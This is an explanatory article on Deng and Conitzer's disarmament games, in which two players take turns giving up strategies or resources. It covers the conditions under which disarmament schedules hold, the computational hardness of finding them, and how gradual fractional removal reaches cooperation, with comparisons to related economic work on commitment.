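# Deng and Conitzer's disarmament games with resources

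## Giving up options by turns: the 2017 disarmament game

In game theory, a disarmament game is a model in which players give up some of their options before they play. They take turns, and on each turn a player either permanently removes some options, in full view of the other, or ends the disarmament. Once it ends, both play with the options they have left. Yuan Deng and Vincent Conitzer, then computer scientists at Duke University, presented the model at two successive AAAI conferences on artificial intelligence. *Disarmament Games* (2017) lets players remove individual strategies. *Disarmament Games with Resources* (2018) lets them remove only resources, such as weapons, because a country that scraps a weapon loses every strategy that would have used it.

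The name comes from international relations, where treaties proceed in stages because a state that disarms first may invite attack. The model also fits two companies that could damage each other with their patents and that sign a series of agreements to reduce the risk.

Giving up an option can help a player, because the opponent's best choice depends on what that player can still do. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in 1960, and Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006), in *Bilateral Commitment*, list some classical cases: a general who burns the bridge behind his troops, a firm that fixes its capacity, and a candidate who promises not to raise taxes beyond some percentage. In most computer science research on commitment before 2017, one player committed and the other responded. Deng and Conitzer open with a game in which commitment by one player achieves nothing, but a great deal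 is achieved when both players remove options.

The example adds a third strategy, Painful, to the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The two players, Row and Column, face the same payoffs, so each cell of the table shows only one number, the payoff to a player who uses the strategy on the left when the opponent uses the one at the top.

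| Player's own strategy | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects | Opponent uses Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Painful** | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Defect is each player's best response to anything the opponent may choose, so both players defect and get 1. If Row gives up Defect and play starts at once, Column still defects. Row's best response is then Painful, which gives Row 0.5 instead of the 0 from Cooperate, and both players get 0.5. But if Column gives up Defect too, both players have only Cooperate and Painful left. Cooperate is the better response to either, so both cooperate and get 3. Once Row has given up Defect, Column gains by doing the same, since it would otherwise get 0.5. Row can foresee this, so Row gains by giving up Defect first.

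If all goes to plan, nobody uses Painful, but as long as Row holds it, Column cannot exploit Row's loss of Defect. In *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024) find the same logic across a branch of the economic literature. Players who could bind themselves to one action keep several, because the extra actions let them credibly threaten anyone who deviates.

### The rules and the test for a schedule

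The model starts from any two-player game with a finite table of payoffs. A position consists of the strategies Row still has, the strategies Column still has, and whose turn it is. The player to move may either permanently remove some of their strategies, keeping at least one, or choose Play, which ends the disarmament. Both players then choose simultaneously from their remaining strategies, at random if they like, and receive the payoffs in the original table. Players cannot pass, because removing nothing counts as choosing Play. Even small tables produce many positions. There are 98 when each player starts with three strategies and about two million when each starts with ten.

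A player's plan specifies a move for every position in the game. Two plans form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own plan. The schedule is the sequence of removals that occurs when both players follow their plans, and the target outcome is the final outcome the schedule is meant to reach.

Deng and Conitzer test a schedule using the security level, the highest payoff a player can guarantee with a mixed strategy (a random choice with fixed probabilities), whatever the opponent does with their remaining options. They show in Lemma 1 that a schedule holds in some Nash equilibrium if and only if, at every position along it, the security level of the player to move is no higher than that player's payoff in the target outcome. In the extended dilemma, the security levels of the players to move are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, all far below the target payoff of 3.

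In one direction of the proof, a player whose security level exceeds the target payoff can get more than the target by choosing Play. For the other direction, each player follows the schedule as long as the other does. If one deviates, the other chooses Play at the next turn, unless play has already begun, and then picks whatever hurts the deviator most. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, this holds the deviator to the security level. Removing an unscheduled set of strategies first does not help the deviator, because it leaves fewer ways to defend. So no deviation yields more than the target payoff, and this threat, made by both players, is enough to support any schedule that passes the test.

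In 2018 Deng and Conitzer restated the lemma, adding the condition that the target outcome must be an equilibrium of the game that remains at the end. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma, without Painful, shows why this condition is needed. Suppose Row chooses Play immediately and the target outcome is mutual cooperation. Row's security level is 1, below the target payoff of 3, so the target passes the original test, but each player would switch to Defect.

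A second weakness is the use of Nash equilibrium as the solution concept. Punishment never happens if both players follow the schedule, so a Nash equilibrium can rely on threats that would hurt the punisher to carry out. A subgame-perfect equilibrium also requires that each threat be worth carrying out if the moment comes. Row's first security level of 0.5 in the extended dilemma assumes that Column would answer an immediate Play with Painful. Column would in fact defect, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0.5, and Row would also get 1. The schedule still holds because 1 is less than 3, but other schedules may depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Deng and Conitzer conceded this in 2018, and added that subgame perfection is hard to handle in table games because computing even one Nash equilibrium of such a game is already hard. They also noted that there is always an equilibrium in which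 nobody disarms, but they think it reasonable to expect players to choose a better one, provided that someone can find it.

### How hard it is to find a schedule

Finding a schedule that reaches a given target outcome can be very hard. Deng and Conitzer proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm, although a proposed solution is quick to check. Checking is quick here because a schedule cannot have more steps than there are strategies to remove, and a standard linear program computes the security level at each step.

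With at most two removals the search is trivial, since each player has only one turn and must use it to drop every strategy that has to go. A third removal gives the first player two turns, and the choice of what to drop first is enough to make the problem NP-complete. The proof starts from a known hard problem about graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. The problem is to decide whether half of the points can be chosen so that every line touches at least one of them. Deng and Conitzer turn a graph with n points into a game in which the first player has one strategy for each point and the second has, among others, one for each line. Each player also has a special strategy, and the target outcome is for both to use it, which gives each a payoff of 1 − 2/n.

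The first player must eventually drop all the point strategies, and the outcome depends on which ones remain after the first removal. If some line touches none of the remaining points, the second player can stop, play that line and guarantee a payoff of 1. If more than half of the points remain, the first player can later stop, choose among them at random and guarantee more than 1 − 2/n. In a schedule that neither player has reason to abandon, the remaining points must therefore form a solution to the graph problem. Allowing more removals makes it possible to get around this construction, but Deng and Conitzer modified it to prevent this, so the problem remains NP-complete with no limit on the schedule's length.

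A related problem is hard even without turns. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, ask whether some removal of strategies, by one player or by several together, is certain to leave everyone at least as well off as before. They assume only that players ignore strictly inferior strategies and play games of identical structure in the same way, not that they reach any particular equilibrium. Deciding whether such a removal exists is also NP-complete, even when there are two players and only one disarms.

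### Capping probabilities, and the problem of the last step

The ordinary prisoner's dilemma needs no search, because no schedule leads to cooperation. Both players would have to give up Defect, and one of them has to go first. If Row goes first, Column can choose Play and defect, which guarantees it 4 instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Row expects this and so keeps Defect.

Deng and Conitzer's remedy is to let players give up part of a strategy by lowering the maximum probability with which they may use it. They suggest that a player could cap a strategy at 70% by arranging to be unable to use it on cloudy days, in a place where 30% of days are cloudy. A cap can also represent the share of a budget or arsenal that a player may devote to one course of action.

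Let p be Row's cap on Defect and q Column's. Both players still want to defect as often as their caps allow, which gives Row a payoff of 3 + p − 3q. Raising a player's cap therefore increases that player's payoff by the same amount and lowers the other's by three times as much. The table shows what happens if the players take turns halving their caps.

| Last to move | Row's cap | Column's cap | Row's payoff if play starts | Column's payoff if play starts |
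|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody yet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Column | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Row | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Column | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Each step lowers the payoff of the player who takes it, so it is worth taking only if the player expects the other to take the next one. Any schedule with a last step therefore fails. The player due to take the last step gains nothing from it and refuses. The step before it then becomes the last, so the other player refuses that one too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first step, so nobody gives up anything. Cooperation fails in the same way in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times.

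Deng and Conitzer therefore make the end of disarmament random. After each step, disarmament stops with probability h and play begins, so no player ever knows that a step is the last. Each step multiplies the mover's cap by a factor k. Following the schedule is then best for both players if h is below 2/3 and k is at least 1/(3(1 − h)). The second condition limits the size of a step. When h is close to zero, the expected payoff from carrying on is close to 3 and k must be at least about a third. If Row cut its cap from 1 to a quarter in one step, Column could stop and get 3.25 instead.

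Disarmament can stop short of full cooperation. If a lone defector gets 12 instead of 4, then once both players have capped their probability of defecting at one half, each expects a payoff of 4. This is more than full cooperation offers, so they have no reason to disarm further. Deng and Conitzer give a schedule for this game in which the caps converge to one half.

Their general result is a folk theorem, the term game theorists use for similar results about repeated games. If some combination of mixed strategies gives each player more than their security level in the original game, then the game with caps has an equilibrium that gives both players at least those payoffs. The proof constructs a schedule in which each player in turn lowers the caps as far as possible, stopping where the opponent's security level reaches the opponent's target payoff. The exact schedule may be infinitely long,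 but a coin with a small enough h approximates it, as does stopping early. In a game with n strategies, stopping after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε leaves neither player able to gain more than nε by deviating. The 2018 paper extends the theorem to divisible resources.

### Earlier results on gradual commitment

Economists had already asked whether players achieve more by committing in stages than by committing all at once, and Bade and colleagues found that in their setting they do not. Each of their two players chooses a number, such as a tax rate, from an interval. Before choosing, both simultaneously narrow their intervals, either once or over a known number of rounds. The players can reach in one round any outcome they can reach in many. *Bilateral commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2009), the published version, keeps this result and adds that commitments can still beat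 every Nash equilibrium of the original game in some cases.

The result depends on a limit to what commitment can achieve. In every outcome the players can reach, at least one of them is choosing the best reply from the original, unrestricted interval. If neither were, both would be at the edge of the range they had kept. Either could then have committed to a slightly better action, close enough to the old one that the other player would stay at the edge. Mutual cooperation in the extended dilemma violates this limit, since Defect is the best reply for both players. It is possible there because players with a finite set of actions can't make slight adjustments, and if one keeps Defect, the other responds with Painful.

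The extended dilemma also reaches 3 for each player without turns. In *Commitment games* (Renou 2009), both players commit at once to some of their strategies, in a single round. Under those rules each player still gets 3, because a player who kept Defect while the other dropped it would get 0.5. The number of rounds can matter in finite games, however. In *Coordinating by Not Committing* (2013), Dutta and Ishii let players eliminate actions simultaneously, with a small payoff penalty, until nobody wants to commit further, and they report that their predictions depend on the number of rounds.

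Bade and colleagues also assume strictly quasi-concave payoffs, roughly meaning that a player's payoff rises to a single best action and falls on either side. They say in a footnote that this excludes games in which players mix over a finite set of strategies. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma is an exception because one number describes each player's mixture, and a payoff of 3 + p − 3q rises steadily with the player's own p, which the assumption permits. Their theorem therefore covers the game with caps, and it agrees with the unravelling argument that under any announced number of rounds, both players end up defecting with certainty. Small steps and taking turns do not prevent this, but uncertainty about when the game ends does.

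Lockwood and Thomas's *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (2002) reaches a similar conclusion using a game with no final period. Two players each choose a level of cooperation every period and can never lower it. The paper names disarmament as an application, since complex weapons are hard to rebuild once destroyed. Because players cannot reduce their cooperation, they can punish each other only by withholding further increases, so cooperation has to rise gradually and always leave room for another increase.

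How far cooperation rises depends on the shape of the payoffs. If they are smooth, cooperation converges to a level strictly below the efficient one, however patient the players are, although the gap shrinks towards zero as patience grows. Near the efficient level, another joint step brings almost no net gain, but a player still gains a lot by skipping their own part of it. In one example, the efficient level is 1, and players who value the next period at 80% of the present one approach 0.8. If payoffs are instead linear up to the efficient level, sufficiently patient players approach full cooperation, and less patient ones do not cooperate at all.

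The prisoner's dilemma with caps belongs to the linear case, since each unit of cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Under Lockwood and Thomas's formulas, players must then value the next period at a fraction δ of the present one that is greater than 1/3, and the remaining distance to full cooperation can shrink each period to 1/(3δ) of its previous size. Replacing δ with 1 − h, the probability that the coin lets disarmament continue, gives Deng and Conitzer's limit on h and their smallest permitted k.

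## Removing resources: which schedules hold, and how hard they are to find

In 2018, Deng and Conitzer moved from removing strategies to removing resources, mainly because a country can seldom give up a single strategy. It cannot give up only the plan of using bombers and submarines together, because scrapping either weapon also rules out other plans. It also cannot give up the option of using nothing, because destroying a weapon would never force it to attack.

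The number of strategies is another difficulty. A player with 20 weapons can use any combination of them, which gives about a million strategies. The payoff table for two such players would have about a trillion cells, but a list of their 40 weapons and what each does fits on a page. Deng and Conitzer therefore describe a game by its list of resources and measure the difficulty of finding a schedule against the length of that list.

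### Games made of resources

In a multi-resource game, each of two players, 0 and 1, holds a set of resources. When play begins, each chooses which of their remaining resources to use. Every resource in use adds a fixed amount, positive or negative, to each player's payoff, and an unused resource adds nothing. Because these amounts are fixed, the model can't represent a missile shield, whose value depends on the missiles it faces. Deng and Conitzer accept this limit because it strengthens their hardness results. If schedules are hard to find in these simple games, they are also hard to find in any broader class that includes them.

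Since resources don't interact, a player's best choice does not depend on what the opponent does. In every Nash equilibrium, both players use all the resources that benefit them and none that hurt them (Proposition 1). They may use or leave a resource worth exactly zero to them. Finding an equilibrium therefore only requires checking the sign of each resource's value to the player, which lets Deng and Conitzer handle subgame perfection here.

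It also follows that disarmament can stop players from harming each other but cannot bind them to help when helping lowers their own payoff. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma shows this because it fits the model in two ways. In one version, both players start with 3, and each holds an attack that gives its user 1 and takes 3 from the other player. In the other, both start with 1, and each holds a gift that lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3. The two versions have the same payoffs, but only in the first can a player give up defection, by destroying the attack. In the second, defecting means keeping the gift, and destroying a resource cannot prevent that.

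The security level, the most a player can guarantee, is easy to compute too. The player uses everything that benefits them, and at worst the opponent uses everything that harms them. By Proposition 2, then:

security level = value to the player of their own beneficial resources + value to the player (a negative number) of the opponent's harmful ones

As before, a schedule holds exactly when the target outcome is an equilibrium of the final game and no player has a security level above their target payoff when it is their turn to move.

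### Dropping the temptation before the deterrent

In Deng and Conitzer's first example, each player holds two resources, x and y. Using x gives the user 1 and lowers the opponent's payoff by 2. Using y lowers the opponent's payoff by the same amount but gives the user nothing. Both players use x in every equilibrium, and in the best one neither uses y, so each gets 1 − 2 = −1. If neither used anything, each would get 0, and three removals lead to that outcome.

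| Step | Player 0 still holds | Player 1 still holds | Next to move | Security level of that player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | x, y | x, y | Player 0 | −3 |
| Player 0 drops x | y | x, y | Player 1 | −1 |
| Player 1 drops x and y | y | nothing | Player 0 | 0 |
| Player 0 drops y | nothing | nothing | Player 1 | 0 |

The schedule holds because no security level exceeds the target payoff of 0. The critical moment is after the first removal, when player 1 could stop and use x against player 0, who has given up their own x. Player 0 would respond with y, leaving player 1 with −1 instead of the 0 from following the schedule.

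The order of the removals matters. If player 0 dropped x and y together, player 1 could choose Play, use x and get 1. Whoever gives up x first must therefore keep y until the other player has also given up x. Resource x tempts a player to break off, and the other player's y makes breaking off unattractive, so y has to be kept longer even though it does nothing except damage. Defect and Painful had the same two roles in the extended prisoner's dilemma.

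### Threats that cost something to carry out

Player 0 loses nothing by using y, so the threat is credible. But the security level also counts threats that would hurt the opponent to carry out. For subgame-perfect equilibria, Deng and Conitzer replace the security level with the security level against a self-preserving player (SLAP), which is what a player can guarantee against an opponent who will not use a resource when doing so would hurt that opponent.

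The same test decides which schedules hold in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the SLAP replaces the security level (Lemma 3). The SLAP leaves out the opponent's threats that would harm the opponent. It also counts any resource that benefits both players, because the opponent would use it anyway and could not credibly withhold it as a punishment. Both changes can only raise the level, so the new test is at least as strict.

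A variation on the example, which is not in the paper, shows the difference. Suppose that using y lowers the user's own payoff by 0.1 instead of leaving it unchanged. The security levels in the table stay the same, so the schedule still holds in a Nash equilibrium. But after player 0 drops x, player 1's SLAP is 1. Player 1 can stop and use x, which leaves player 0 with −2. Player 0 would not use y in return, because that would lower its payoff to −2.1. Player 1 therefore prefers to stop, and player 0, foreseeing this, never drops x. No other order helps, since whoever gives up x first ends up in the same position.

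Making y slightly profitable also fails. If y gives its user 0.1, player 0 has a credible threat but will not drop y at the end, because stopping then yields 0.1 and continuing yields 0.

More generally, Lemma 3 implies that whole removals achieve nothing under subgame perfection unless some resource is worth exactly zero to its owner. Without such a resource, players use everything that benefits them and nothing else, wherever disarmament stops. At the last step where a player gives up something beneficial, that player could choose Play instead and keep the benefit, and the opponent would use the same resources either way. That step therefore fails, and so does any schedule that contains such a step. The same unravelling ruled out a fixed last step in the prisoner's dilemma with caps. A resource with zero value avoids it because its owner is indifferent to using it, and so may use it if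 the other player breaks off and leave it unused otherwise.

That is a narrow basis for a theory of disarmament by whole weapons, since few weapons can be used without any loss to the user. Most schedules that hold in Nash equilibrium will depend on a threat that a player would lose by carrying out.

### From easy to hard

Finding some equilibrium of a disarmament game with resources is easy. By Theorem 1, any equilibrium of the original game can be turned into a subgame-perfect equilibrium (one without empty threats) in which nobody disarms. Both players choose Play at every opportunity, then use whatever remains of the resources they would have used at the start. A player who disarms alone gives up options and gets nothing in return, because the opponent ends the disarmament at once and behaves as before. In the example with x and y, both players get −1 in this equilibrium.

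The difficulty begins when the players want a particular outcome.

| Task | Difficulty | Type of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Find some equilibrium | Easy | Nash and subgame-perfect |
| Reach a given outcome in at most two removals | Easy | Nash |
| Reach a given outcome in at most three removals | Weakly NP-complete | Nash and subgame-perfect |
| Reach a given outcome in any number of removals | Strongly NP-complete | Nash and subgame-perfect |

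A weakly NP-complete problem is hard only when its numbers are very large. An algorithm can solve it in time that grows moderately with the values of the numbers, but a 30-digit number is large enough to make that time impractical. A strongly NP-complete problem stays hard even when all its numbers are small.

Checking a proposed schedule is quick in every case, since each step takes only some addition. By contrast, in the setting of Sauerberg and Oesterheld, where a removal must be certain to leave everyone at least as well off, checking even one removal is as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. Nobody knows a fast general method for this, although it is probably easier than an NP-complete problem.

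### Three removals and a sum

As in the 2017 game, the hard part with three removals is choosing the first step. Deng and Conitzer show that this can be as hard as SUBSET-SUM, the problem of deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a given total. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 6 and the total is 8, their construction produces the following game, apart from tiny adjustments to the values.

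| Resource | Owner | Value to owner | Value to opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 3 | Player 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Weight 5 | Player 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Weight 6 | Player 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Deterrent | Player 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Big weapon | Player 1 | 14 | −14 |
| Deterrent | Player 1 | 0 | −6 |

In the target outcome, nobody uses anything and both players get 0. To reach it, player 0 must give up all three weights and player 1 must give up the big weapon. The deterrents can stay because their owners gain nothing from using them. The only order that works is for player 0 to drop some of the weights, then player 1 to drop the big weapon, and then player 0 to drop the remaining weights.

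Let D be the total weight that player 0 drops first. Player 1 can then stop and use the big weapon for 14, but loses 8 to player 0's deterrent and 14 − D to the remaining weights. This guarantees player 1 a payoff of D − 8. If player 1 drops the big weapon instead, player 0 can stop and use the remaining weights for 14 − D, but loses 6 to player 1's deterrent. This guarantees player 0 a payoff of 8 − D.

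| Weights dropped first | D | Player 1's guarantee from stopping next | Player 0's guarantee from stopping after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | −5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 6 | 9 | 1 | −1 |

If player 0 drops too little in the first step, they will be tempted to stop later, and if they drop too much, player 1 will be tempted to stop at once. Only a first step of exactly 8 removes both temptations, so finding the schedule also means finding the numbers that add up to 8. Giving up the deterrents early does not remove this requirement. For instance, if player 0 dropped theirs along with some weights, player 1 could stop and be sure of a gain.

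The tiny adjustments make every weight, and the big weapon, lower the opponent's payoff by slightly more than it raises the owner's, so the target alone has the highest total payoff. Finding the equilibrium that is best for the two players together is therefore hard as well.

The result also holds under subgame perfection because no resource in this game hurts its owner or helps the opponent, which makes the SLAP equal to the security level. But the game depends on its two deterrents being worth exactly zero to their owners.

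SUBSET-SUM is only weakly NP-complete. Dynamic programming solves it quickly when the totals are not too large, by going through the numbers one by one and keeping a list of all the totals reached so far. Deng and Conitzer use the same technique to find schedules with a limited number of removals.

Deng and Conitzer show that the problem without a limit is strongly NP-complete by a reduction from 3-PARTITION, the task of dividing a set of numbers into groups of three with equal sums. Player 0 again holds one resource for each number. Player 1 holds one large weapon for each group, worth exactly the required sum. Whenever player 0 gives up resources, their total must match one of player 1's weapons, since otherwise one of the players would stop. Each number is between a quarter and a half of the required sum, so each match takes exactly three of them. By the end, the schedule has divided all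 the numbers into groups. 3-PARTITION stays hard when the numbers are small, and the schedule gets longer as the number of groups grows.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Hardness matters because players can only follow a schedule that someone has found. In *Computational foundations of the human world*, Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that if a society's best outcome takes exponential time to compute, its existence is irrelevant in practice.

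But NP-completeness describes only the worst case, which can be far from typical. The standard example is the simplex method for linear programs, which takes exponential time on some contrived problems but routinely solves real ones with millions of variables. Roughgarden (2020) discusses this example at length in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*.

SUBSET-SUM is often easy. In *Subset Sum in Almost-Linear Time*, Jin and Mao (2026) give an algorithm whose running time is almost proportional to the largest number, plus the time to read the input. They also note that if the numbers are random and not too large, some selection almost certainly adds up to any total that is not close to zero or to the sum of all the numbers. Player 0 would then almost always have a suitable first step. But random problems are not always easy. For number partitioning, in which the target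 is half the sum of all the numbers, Mertens reviews results in *The Easiest Hard Problem* that show a sharp transition between an easy and a hard phase.

When the numbers are very large, the best known methods still take exponential time. For about fifty years, the fastest known method took roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n numbers. Li and Ye (2026), in *Subset Sum via Partial Match*, lowered the exponent to just under 0.499998n, and OpenAI had reached 0.49n a few days or weeks earlier. Even the larger improvement only halves the work for 100 numbers.

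In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI both refuted a more general assumption about hard problems, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which implied that some NP-complete problems always require exponential time in the worst case. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation followed within a month. These results have had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory. It is still unknown whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms.

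When arsenals are small, a computer can check every possible first step. If player 0 has 20 resources and the schedule has at most three removals, there are only about a million. With 60 resources there would be about a billion billion, but dynamic programming is still fast if the resources' values are rounded, and nobody knows the value of a weapon to 30 digits. Rounding does not help in the same way with long schedules, where the problem is strongly NP-complete. Deng and Conitzer report no experiments on how often such games are hard in practice.

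## Divisible resources: how small steps reach cooperation

Deng and Conitzer also studied resources that players can give up a little at a time, such as money, fuel or a large stock of identical missiles. Under fractional removal, a player permanently gives up any fraction of a resource and can still use the rest once play begins. Half a resource has half the effect on everyone. With divisible resources, players no longer need a deterrent they can use with no loss at all to themselves, and finding a schedule becomes easy unless they insist on the shortest one.

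### Halving in turn

In the earlier example without its deterrent, each player holds only x, which adds 1 to its user's payoff and takes 2 from the opponent's. Giving up x all at once cannot help, because once one player does so, nothing stops the other from using theirs. Deng and Conitzer instead have the players take turns halving what they hold.

| Last to move | Player 0 holds | Player 1 holds | Player 0's payoff if play starts | Player 1's payoff if play starts |
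|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody yet | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Player 0 | 1/2 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Player 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Player 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Player 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Stopping on their own turn gives player 1 a payoff of 0, the same as completing the schedule, and gives player 0 less than 0, so neither gains by stopping. The threat to use the remaining x is also credible, because a player who still holds some benefits from using it. With whole resources, x was the temptation and a separate resource, y, was the deterrent. A divisible x serves as both, because the part a player has kept deters the other from stopping.

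A player who makes a cut must keep at least half of what the other player holds. Otherwise the other player's security level would exceed the target payoff of 0, because a player who holds a fraction a of x and faces an opponent who holds c has a security level of a − 2c.

Players can reduce their holdings faster than by halving and still obey this rule. After player 0 has cut to a half, player 1 can cut to a quarter, then player 0 to an eighth, and so on. Lockwood and Thomas's formula for linear payoffs gives halving in this game if the players are very patient, but in their main model both players move at the same time. Players who take turns see the other's latest cut before making their own, so each can cut to a quarter of their previous holding.

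In all these schedules the players approach zero without reaching it. A known last step would unravel the schedule, as it did in the 2017 paper, so they need either an endless schedule or a random ending. A random ending slows disarmament slightly. If there is a 1% chance that disarmament stops after each step, a player must keep about 50.5% of their holding at each step instead of 50%.

### Which outcomes are within reach

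The folk theorem of 2017 covered two players. For divisible resources, Deng and Conitzer prove one for any number (Theorem 5). A target outcome specifies how much of each resource every player ends up using. Some Nash equilibrium has a schedule that leads there if two conditions hold:

- every player's target payoff is higher than their security level at the start;
- no player has to use a resource that hurts them.

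The first condition allows a player to make the first cut. If x gave its user 2 instead of 1, each player's security level would already be 0 at the start, and any cut would give the opponent a reason to stop.

The second condition is new. In the 2017 model, players could cap the probability of any strategy, including doing nothing, and so could commit to acting against their own interest. They cannot do this by giving up resources, so they cannot commit to gifts that lower their own payoff, however finely they can divide the resources.

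The theorem also holds for subgame-perfect equilibrium if the security level is replaced by the SLAP, which leaves out threats that would hurt the player making them. Fewer targets then qualify, but many still do. For example, no schedule of whole removals could be sustained in the variation where each player also holds y and using y lowers the user's payoff by 0.1. With divisible resources, the players can ignore y and halve x as before, because the target of 0 is above each player's starting SLAP of −1.

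With three or more players, the rules need an extra move, which Deng and Conitzer call Pass. Two players may have to make several cuts in turn while a third waits, and without Pass the third would have to give something up or end the disarmament. Passing keeps the disarmament going unless all the players pass in a row, and then play begins. Anyone can still choose Play at any time.

The theorem also covers lopsided outcomes. In the game with only x, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 gives up everything and player 0 keeps 40%. Player 0 gets 0.4 and player 1 gets −0.8, which is better for player 1 than the −1 from no disarmament. Player 0 prefers this outcome to full disarmament and player 1 does not, and the theorem does not predict which of the two they will reach. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) raises this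 problem for folk theorems about commitment in general, including the one from 2017. Players who could reach any efficient outcome may still fail to agree on one, because whether a proposal is an improvement depends on what each of them expects to happen without it.

### A schedule for any number of players

In the two-player game with x, both players can cut as far as the rule allows. Three players who do the same can get stuck. Suppose each holds a resource that raises its user's payoff by 1 and lowers each other player's payoff by 2/3. If all three use their resources, each gets −1/3, so all of them would gain from disarming completely. The first player can cut to a half. The other two then have security levels of 1 − (2/3)(1/2 + 1) = 0, exactly their target. If either of them gives up anything, the other gains by stopping. Disarmament ends there because the first player cannot take back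 what it gave up.

The first player should have cut less. The algorithm that Deng and Conitzer use to prove their theorem works in sweeps, and in each sweep every player makes one cut of the same size. Let l be the share that each player still holds of everything they will eventually give up, so that l starts at 1. A sweep among n players goes as follows:

1. For each player, find the lowest share that this player alone could cut to, with everyone else staying at l, before someone's security level rose above their target.
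2. Take the highest of these shares and call it m.
3. Have each player in turn cut from l to l − (l − m)/n, which is only one nth of the way to m.

In the three-player game, m is 1/2, so each player cuts their holdings to 5/6 of the starting amount in the first sweep. No security level rises above −1/9 during that sweep. Each later sweep multiplies the holdings by 5/6 again, and the players approach full disarmament without getting stuck.

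The method works because security levels are linear in the fractions that players hold, so each unit of a resource given up changes a security level by a fixed amount. A position is safe if no player's security level exceeds their target. By linearity, the average of several safe positions is also safe; that is, the safe positions form a convex set (Lemma 4).

For example, after two cuts in the three-player game, the players hold 5/6, 5/6 and 1. This is the average of three positions: one where only the first player has cut to a half, one where only the second player has, and one where nobody has cut anything. All three are safe, so their average is too. The same reasoning applies to every step of every sweep, which is why each cut goes only one nth of the way.

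Linearity depends on the assumption that resources do not interact. Deng and Conitzer say their positive results for fractional removal hold under a much weaker assumption, but they leave out the details to keep the paper readable.

### How long disarmament takes

The algorithm makes small cuts, so it needs more moves. In the two-player game with x, either player alone could cut to half of what they have, but each sweep goes only halfway to that limit and leaves both with 3/4 of what they had. The table shows how many moves different schedules need before both players hold less than 1% of x.

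| Schedule | Smallest share a player may keep | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest cuts | Half of what the other player holds | 8 |
| Halving | Half of their own holding | 14 |
| Algorithm for any number of players | Three quarters of their own holding | 34 |

However, the algorithm takes only about 16 more moves to get from 1% down to 0.1%, and about 16 more to reach 0.01%.

Theorem 6 gives the general bound. For any small ε, the algorithm produces a schedule whose length grows no faster than n² log(1/ε), where n is the number of players. The schedule ends with every player within Vε of their target payoff, and nobody can gain more than Vε by deviating. V is the sum of all the resources' values to all the players, ignoring minus signs. In the game with x, V is 6, so at ε = 1% no player could gain more than 0.06 by deviating. The bound contains n² because each sweep takes n moves and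 covers only one nth of the possible distance.

By contrast, under the 1/ε bound that Deng and Conitzer proved for mixed strategies in 2017, ten times the precision may take ten times as many steps. In that result, n is the number of strategies, not players. The bound is only an upper limit, and some of the 2017 schedules need far fewer steps. In the prisoner's dilemma where a lone defector gets 12, each later round shrinks the caps' distance from one half to about 5/7 of its previous size. Payoffs in that game include the product of the two players' probabilities, so the safe positions do not form a convex set and the 2018 argument does not apply.

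An approximate equilibrium is also the most that players can hope for when a resource is not perfectly divisible. Suppose x is an arsenal of 100 identical missiles. The fastest cuts, rounded up to whole missiles, take the two players from 100 each to one each in eight alternating moves, which leave the moving player with 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2, 1 and 1 missiles. This schedule is not an exact equilibrium, because it has a known last step. But neither player can gain more than 0.01, the value of one missile to its owner, by stopping at any point. Whether the schedule holds in practice depends on whether a player would stop for so small a gain.

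The bound in Theorem 6 also has a hidden factor that depends on the game. Suppose x gives its user 1.98 instead of 1 and still reduces the opponent's payoff by 2. A player must now keep at least 99% of what the other holds, because the temptation to stop is almost as large as the harm that deters it. The algorithm cuts halfway to that limit, so each sweep leaves 99.5%, and getting below 1% takes 919 sweeps, or 1,838 moves. Even the largest allowed cuts would take 460 moves.

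Approximate equilibria can take fewer moves than these numbers. At ε = 1%, the theorem allows gains from deviating of about 0.08 in this game, and players who would ignore gains of that size could finish in about two dozen moves. But full disarmament raises each player's payoff only from −0.02 to 0. Players indifferent to 0.08 would have little reason to disarm for 0.02, so the shorter schedule has little practical meaning here.

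Small steps also help with promises of payment, for a somewhat different reason. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025), players promise before the game to pay each other if certain outcomes occur. Without a limit on these promises, one player can use them to change the game in their own favor. In a version of Chicken, where each driver wants the other to swerve, driver A promises to pay driver B 20 if A swerves and B goes straight. Swerving is now so expensive for A that A will certainly go straight, and B has to swerve.

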